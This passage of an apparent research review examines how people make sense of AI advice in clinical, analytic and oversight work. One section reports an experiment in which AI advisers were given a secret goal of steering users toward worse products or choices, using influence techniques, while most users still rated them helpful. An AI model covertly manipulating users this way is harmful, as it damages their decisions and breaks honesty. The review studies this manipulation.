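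The last check would show how much the agent's preferences mattered, even if the analyst could not remember where an argument came from. Jain's premise governance, which labels the assumptions behind a decision as contested or committed, could prompt people to run the same check before acting. But an agent can also run all 16 analyses and write a careful discussion of them. That would improve the report and benefit the cooperative without improving the analyst's understanding.

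*Beyond Black Boxes* faces a similar difficulty with business strategy, where a decision may take years to prove right or wrong. The trial compares a specialised AI system called Aristotle with general AI and with no AI. One of its outcomes is the quality of the decision maker's theory, the reasoning behind the strategy. This is a sensible measure of whether a strategy has good support, but as evidence of sensemaking it has the same weakness as the analysts' written reasons, because a good theory may be the AI's work. Researchers could give people a new fact and ask them to revise their theory without the AI, which would be hard to do by repeating what the AI had written.

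### Tasks where some answers are better

Other experiments used options that differed in quality, which makes harm easier to see. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people discussed everyday decisions with one of three AI advisers. Some people chose products such as fitness trackers, and others considered emotional problems such as a fight with a close friend. The researchers designed each decision to have one best option and three worse ones. One adviser was neutral. The other two had a secret goal of promoting a worse option, and one of these also used established techniques of influence.

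People rated the options before and after the conversation. The advisers with a secret goal made the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times as high. A sixfold increase in the odds would raise a 20 per cent chance of preferring it to 60 per cent. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for products and 20 for emotional problems.

Most people still called the advisers that were trying to mislead them helpful. For products, 79 to 87 per cent did, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. For emotional problems, 76 to 87 per cent did, compared with 87 per cent for the neutral adviser. Perceived helpfulness was a poor guide here to whether the conversation had improved anyone's judgement. Because these advisers were designed to mislead, the experiment provides little evidence about how often honest AI advice makes decisions worse.

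AI can also greatly improve decisions. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) of Microsoft tested one of the company's own products, an agent that helps security analysts decide whether emails reported by users are attempts at fraud, a question with a right answer. Compared with a control group, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many fraudulent emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77 per cent more accurate. The agent's written explanations and its ordering of the emails both made analysts more efficient.

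An analyst can check many such explanations quickly, for instance by seeing whether a link leads to an unfamiliar website. The explanations may therefore have helped by making answers easier to verify, which is the reason Fok and Weld give. But simply accepting the verdicts of a very accurate agent would also make analysts faster and more accurate.

In the trial with the farming cooperative, 50 analysts used the agent and 11 others chose to do the task without it. Reviewers who did not know who had used the agent checked everyone's work. They found serious errors of method or coding in the work of 3 of the 50 agent users (6 per cent) and 6 of the 11 others (55 per cent). Agent users also finished faster, with a median time of 65 minutes against 90.

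This comparison was not randomised. Analysts who turn down an AI agent may differ from the others in skill, working habits or effort, and 11 people is a very small group. Even so, it is plausible that the agent prevented errors, since it wrote much of the code. That would be a direct effect on the quality of the analysis.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives less reason to delegate work to AI. Twenty professionals thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they completed less of the test.

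These findings are compatible because an agent may make fewer mistakes than most people working alone, while people who delegate everything to it miss the mistakes it does make. The professionals chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated most may also have been the least able to solve the problems.

Expertise seems to have helped more in the hiring test than in the farming task, where experience, education and self-rated skill did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. One likely reason is that experts who inspect an agent's work can find mistakes in the code, but a defensible choice of method isn't a mistake. The farming trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience.

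## Interviews, workplace observation and surveys

In most experiments, people work alone for an hour or so with an AI they will never use again. At work, they can ask a colleague or order another test, and they face the consequences of their decisions. Interviews and workplace observation therefore show more of how people make sense of an AI's output, including the social side that Weick emphasised, but they rarely establish whether the decisions were right.

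### Radiologists who questioned the AI

Lebovitz and colleagues started their fieldwork in January 2019 and spent more than 500 hours over ten months with 40 radiologists. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The AI tools in the three departments all used neural networks, had high reported performance and presented results without explanations. The radiologists looked at the AI's result only after forming their own view. In all three departments the two often differed, which left the radiologists less certain.

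Only the lung radiologists regularly investigated disagreements with the AI. When the software marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the CT scan, changed the contrast and checked older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this practice "AI interrogation". One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another examined two marks and recognised them as normal pieces of bone. Radiologists in the breast cancer and bone age departments mostly ignored the AI's result or accepted it without much reflection.

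In data-frame terms, the lung radiologists questioned their frame and compared it with another, without any explanation from the software. None of the tools gave explanations, so explanations cannot account for the difference between departments. Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, and attitudes to AI were similar throughout. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the images may explain the difference, because a CT scan has many slices and settings to explore, while mammograms and X-rays allow a different kind of analysis. If that is the reason, a designer might encourage more sensemaking by giving people material to check an output against than by explaining the output, which would fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification. But the departments also differed in disease and software, and three departments are too few to separate these causes.

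When the lung software agreed with them, the radiologists felt reassured and moved on quickly. This fits the view that sensemaking needs a trigger.

The study examined whether radiologists took the AI's results into account, not whether their diagnoses were correct. The two spots that one radiologist added may have been tumours or harmless tissue. Lebovitz and colleagues treat the lung department as the success, but ignoring the AI would have been sensible in the other two departments if their tools had little to add.

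The tools in this study predate language models that can write out their reasons, and later fieldwork has taken up other questions. Ehsan and colleagues followed the use of AI in radiation oncology for a year, mainly to see how it affected people's skills and autonomy. *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2026) examines "artificial certainty", rather than the uncertainty AI can cause, and what it means for experts' authority.

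### Doctors thinking aloud about right and wrong advice

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, recorded the reasoning and accuracy of 47 medical students and junior doctors, who thought aloud while deciding whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. Each participant diagnosed one patient without AI and two with it. The researchers made up the AI's diagnoses, one right and one wrong, and told participants that the system was 90 per cent accurate. The scan and a table of lung measurements on the same screen always pointed to the right answer, so participants had the means to catch the wrong diagnosis.

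Participants were right 77 per cent of the time without AI, 90 per cent with a correct AI verdict and 55 per cent with a wrong one. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong verdict, 36 had first formed the right diagnosis, but only 24 gave it in the end, so at least 12 abandoned a correct diagnosis. Jussupow and colleagues estimate that with an AI that really was right nine times out of ten, participants would have reached 87 per cent, which is better than they did alone but slightly worse than if they had accepted every verdict.

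The researchers used Klein's concepts, such as building a frame, detecting a problem, and preserving or changing the frame, to code what participants said. They also noted how people judged their own reasoning and the AI's. One participant thought it would be stupid not to believe a system that had learned the task. Another tried to work out which lung measurement had led the AI to its verdict. Jussupow and colleagues conclude that wrong diagnoses often came from relying on general beliefs like the first participant's instead of the data, or from searching the data too superficially. Participants who resisted the wrong verdict did not differ from the others in clinical experience or self-rated expertise.

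This study comes closer than most to measuring sensemaking as the theories define it and then scoring the decision. However, the researchers varied whether the advice was correct, not how the system presented it, so the results bear only on the link from sensemaking to decisions. They also derived their categories of reasoning from the same sessions whose errors they wanted to explain. They compared the results with those of 12 experienced radiologists and 21 more novices, but a stronger test would fix the categories first and then predict who will make errors.

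### Separate pieces of AI information in intensive care

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a more recent study, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) varied what the AI showed. They think researchers have paid too much attention to whether people accept an AI's recommendation. They treat a screen as a set of cues, each of which may influence a different part of someone's reasoning. They studied the treatment of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give, whether to remove fluid with diuretics, and whether to raise the blood pressure with drugs called vasopressors, and guidelines leave much of this open.

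The researchers first joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds and interviewed some of the staff. They then asked 25 fellows, qualified doctors in specialist training, to think aloud about four real past cases. Each fellow used a different AI screen for each of three cases and had no AI for the fourth. The AI found the 100 patients in a hospital database who were most similar to the patient in the case, and built eight kinds of cue from them.

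| Cue | What the doctor saw | How it could influence reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent features | What the patient had in common with similar patients | No influence observed |
| Unusual features | What set the patient apart from them | Sent doctors looking for evidence to resolve a contradiction |
| Risk score | How likely the patient was to need vasopressors, or to die | A middling risk led some to try a small treatment and watch the response |
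| Difference in risk between plans | Whether similar patients did better on a particular treatment | Helped doctors choose between plans, or prompted a new hypothesis |
| How common an action was | How often doctors had treated similar patients this way | Made doctors doubt a plan that few others had chosen |
| Consensus | Whether doctors had chosen one plan in over 60 per cent of similar cases | Settled a choice, or showed that there might be no single right answer |
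| Mention of a plan | A treatment listed as an option | Made doctors consider it |
| Recommended plan | A treatment presented as the best | Doctors accepted it, adapted it or argued against it |

The clearest case of sensemaking concerned a patient the researchers call Deborah. The unusual-features cue flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids, but her notes said a recent scan had found none. Four of the five doctors who saw the cue looked for further evidence, decided the valve problem was over, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. The cue thus led doctors towards giving more fluid, although it seemed to suggest caution. A researcher who counted only agreement with the AI would have missed this or recorded it as a rejection.

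For another patient, Richard, 12 of the 19 doctors who saw diuretics mentioned on the screen considered giving them, and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. With so few people, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Even if the effect is real, it may not depend on the quality of the AI's information, because seeing an option listed could be enough to make a doctor think of it.

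It is unknown whether these changes were improvements. Deborah's original doctor had also given her more than a litre of fluid, but the study's summary of Richard's original treatment lists no diuretic. For a third patient, Esther, everyone who saw that most doctors had avoided vasopressors chose to give fluids, whereas her original doctor had given diuretics to remove fluid. The original decisions are not a standard of correctness, and Sivaraman and colleagues did not try to measure whether any cue improved decisions.

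The study suggests why experiments comparing types of explanation conflict. Sivaraman and colleagues discuss two such experiments. The first, by Chen and colleagues, favoured explanations by example. Participants saw several examples and whether the AI had been right about each, while the feature explanation gave every feature equal visual weight. The second, by Prinster and colleagues, favoured explanations by feature. Participants saw only one example, but the feature explanation highlighted a particular region of the X-ray. Each experiment may have favoured whichever explanation carried more useful information. This interpretation came after the results were known, but researchers could test it by removing one cue at a time from the same system.

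### What clinicians say they need

The doctors in intensive care wanted help mainly with decisions that guidelines leave open, and on routine decisions they wanted the AI to confirm standard practice. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the information clinicians want depends on their role and the decision they face. They reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce AI in health care. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an earlier paper based on the same interviews, reported what each group thought clinicians should know. Mingels and colleagues now criticise that paper's underlying assumption that more and better information leads to safe use.

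The clinicians cared more about how to use a model's output than about how the model worked. They wanted to know which patients it suited, what its limits were and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. The AI experts put more emphasis on performance figures. One expert said doctors understand that a higher score is better, but that most of them probably assume it applies equally to every patient. A doctor who assumes this has a wrong mental model of the AI, even if the software reports its score clearly.

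Some clinicians learned about a system by experimenting with it. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the predicted response to treatment would change. This is the kind of sensemaking described in Russell's learning loop, and it could be a clever way to add information that the model lacks. But if the model learned from patients' real ages, its prediction for a typical 70-year-old may be too optimistic for an 80-year-old, however fit. Only a comparison with such patients' outcomes could settle this, and the interviews contain no such data.

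The interviews have other limits as a guide to design. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, and all eight worked in specialist or university hospitals. The interviewer asked about information needs and showed examples of documentation, so the conversations centred on those. Stated preferences are also not good evidence of what would improve decisions, since people in the food experiment caught fewer mistakes with the explanation they preferred.

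Reviews of qualitative research inherit these limits. Whitelock-Wainwright and colleagues found that negative emotions, inaccurate data and an unsupportive workplace culture can each prevent doctors from making sense of data about their own performance. These factors could plausibly moderate any effect of a design. But the review deliberately excluded quantitative results, so it could not estimate whether better sensemaking improved practice. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* was originally meant to include only studies of systems in actual use, but it found so few that it added studies in simulated settings.

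### Three months of overseeing an AI

Most of these studies observe people at only one point in time, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each week, every tutor reviewed at least five of the assistant's conversations and commented on how it should have behaved. The researchers also attended 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

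By the first workshop, after six weeks, the tutors found the work repetitive. They did not know whether their comments had any effect, and they were unsure how a good assistant would behave. One later noticed having criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Sensemaking theory would lead us to expect such difficulties, because people revise their account of a situation when they see the results of acting on it, and these tutors saw almost no results from their comments.

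In week nine the researchers changed the interface in several ways. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, once. The results were mixed:

- The filter let tutors choose more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them a sense of community.
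- Tutors used some features in unplanned ways. One saved conversations in order to discuss them with colleagues, which is sensemaking of the social kind.
- Tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered, since a single revision of the assistant was not enough to show them.
- They still lacked a shared standard for the assistant's behaviour. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply one, because somebody in the organisation has to decide what the assistant ought to do.

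If the people who use a system have no agreed idea of a good decision, a design can change how they think without making their decisions better or worse by any common measure. Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced the work and did not score the tutors' comments. The study had no comparison group and covered only about three weeks of the new interface, so even the changes in the tutors' experience could have other causes, such as the approaching end of term.

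In the second workshop, tutors praised the new contact with colleagues, yet all but one rated the task in the questionnaire as no more sociable than before. Faas and colleagues suspect that the sharing feature had made the tutors notice how little contact the work still offered. If so, their standard for sociability had changed along with their experience. Ratings of understanding could shift in the same way. A radiologist who learns more about her software might realise how little she knows and give herself a lower score.

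### Surveys and the problem of a single questionnaire

Research in companies has also relied on interviews. Li, Namvar and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Based Decision-Making*, interviewed 31 machine-learning experts and users. They adapted Weick's theory into a sequence of recognising what machine learning can do, exploring opportunities, assessing a model's results and acting on them. Hao, Demir and Eyers (2025), in *Beyond human-in-the-loop*, carried out 28 interviews in nine firms known for their use of AI in operations and supply chains. They found that people contributed context and ethical oversight, especially when a situation was uncertain. Because they chose leading firms, they could not compare them with firms where people made poor sense of the AI, and so could not tell how much good sensemaking had contributed.

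Researchers can use a survey to measure such a process across hundreds of firms. They might ask managers how far they agree with statements about their use of AI, their ability to make sense of its results, and the quality of their decisions. The researchers can then treat the answers about sensemaking as the mediator between AI use and decision quality, and estimate both links together in a structural model. Researchers have studied similar questions about data analytics. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Ghasemaghaei on whether using analytics improves the quality of firms' decisions and what role knowledge sharing plays.

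When one person answers every question, both links can come out too strong. Some people give favourable answers to almost anything, because they are cheerful, want to look competent or tend to agree with statements. Suppose that AI use, sensemaking and decision quality are in truth completely unrelated, but that this tendency accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in each set of answers. With all three put on a common scale, the analysis would go as follows:

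1. Any two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.3, entirely because of the tendency.
2. The link from AI use to sensemaking is therefore $a = 0.3$, although the true value is 0.
3. The link from sensemaking to decision quality, with AI use held fixed, is $b = (0.3 - 0.3^2)/(1 - 0.3^2) = 0.23$. Its true value is also 0.
4. The indirect effect comes out as $0.3 \times 0.23 = 0.07$, and the direct effect as 0.23.

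In a survey of 300 managers, both links would be clearly significant. The researchers would report that AI use improves decisions partly by improving sensemaking.

In a survey, a shared cause distorts the first link as well as the second, unlike confounding in a randomised experiment, because nobody assigns AI use. That cause may be how people fill in forms rather than anything that happens at work.

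The researchers would need independent measures of both decision quality and AI use. Taking decision quality from audited results would remove the false link between sensemaking and decisions. But the same manager would still be reporting both AI use and sensemaking, so removing the false link between those two would require taking AI use from the software's own records. Sending the questions out in two parts, a few weeks apart, would reduce the influence of a passing mood but not that of a lasting habit of agreeing.

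Even an honest manager without any such habit may be a poor judge of decision quality. She may not know what would have happened had she chosen differently, and in a large firm she may be answering for colleagues whose decisions she never saw. Even just after finishing the task, the analysts who worked with a coding agent did not reliably credit it for arguments they had taken from it. A survey's result therefore depends heavily on who answered, how the questions described sensemaking, and whether anyone other than the respondent judged the decisions.

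### Adding outcomes to fieldwork

Fieldwork captures working conditions that experiments leave out, but it makes decision quality harder to measure. Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists search old scans under time pressure while patients waited for an answer, but did not score their diagnoses. Jussupow and colleagues could score every diagnosis because they chose patients whose condition was already clear, though their participants had no colleagues to consult and no patient to worry about. At work, decisions are hard to score because the right answer often comes late, if at all. Comparing departments is also difficult because people get different cases and decide for themselves when to consult the AI, so a department that questions its software more may simply have harder cases.

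A hospital could do some of both. It could show the line about the irregular edge in randomly chosen weeks and hide it in the others. The software would record whether radiologists opened old films before making a diagnosis, and an observer could sit with a few radiologists to learn what they were looking for. To judge the results, a panel of specialists, like the one in the experiment with 227 radiologists, could reread a random sample of all the scans without knowing which version of the software the radiologist had used. Biopsies alone would be a biased measure, because doctors order them mainly for patients they already suspect have cancer, so a cancer that everyone missed might not show up for years.

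The radiologists would soon notice that the line appeared only in some weeks, and some might remember to look for irregular edges in the weeks without it, which would make the line seem less useful than it was. Assigning whole departments to one version would reduce the problem, but the hospital would then need many departments, since three could easily differ for reasons unrelated to the software.
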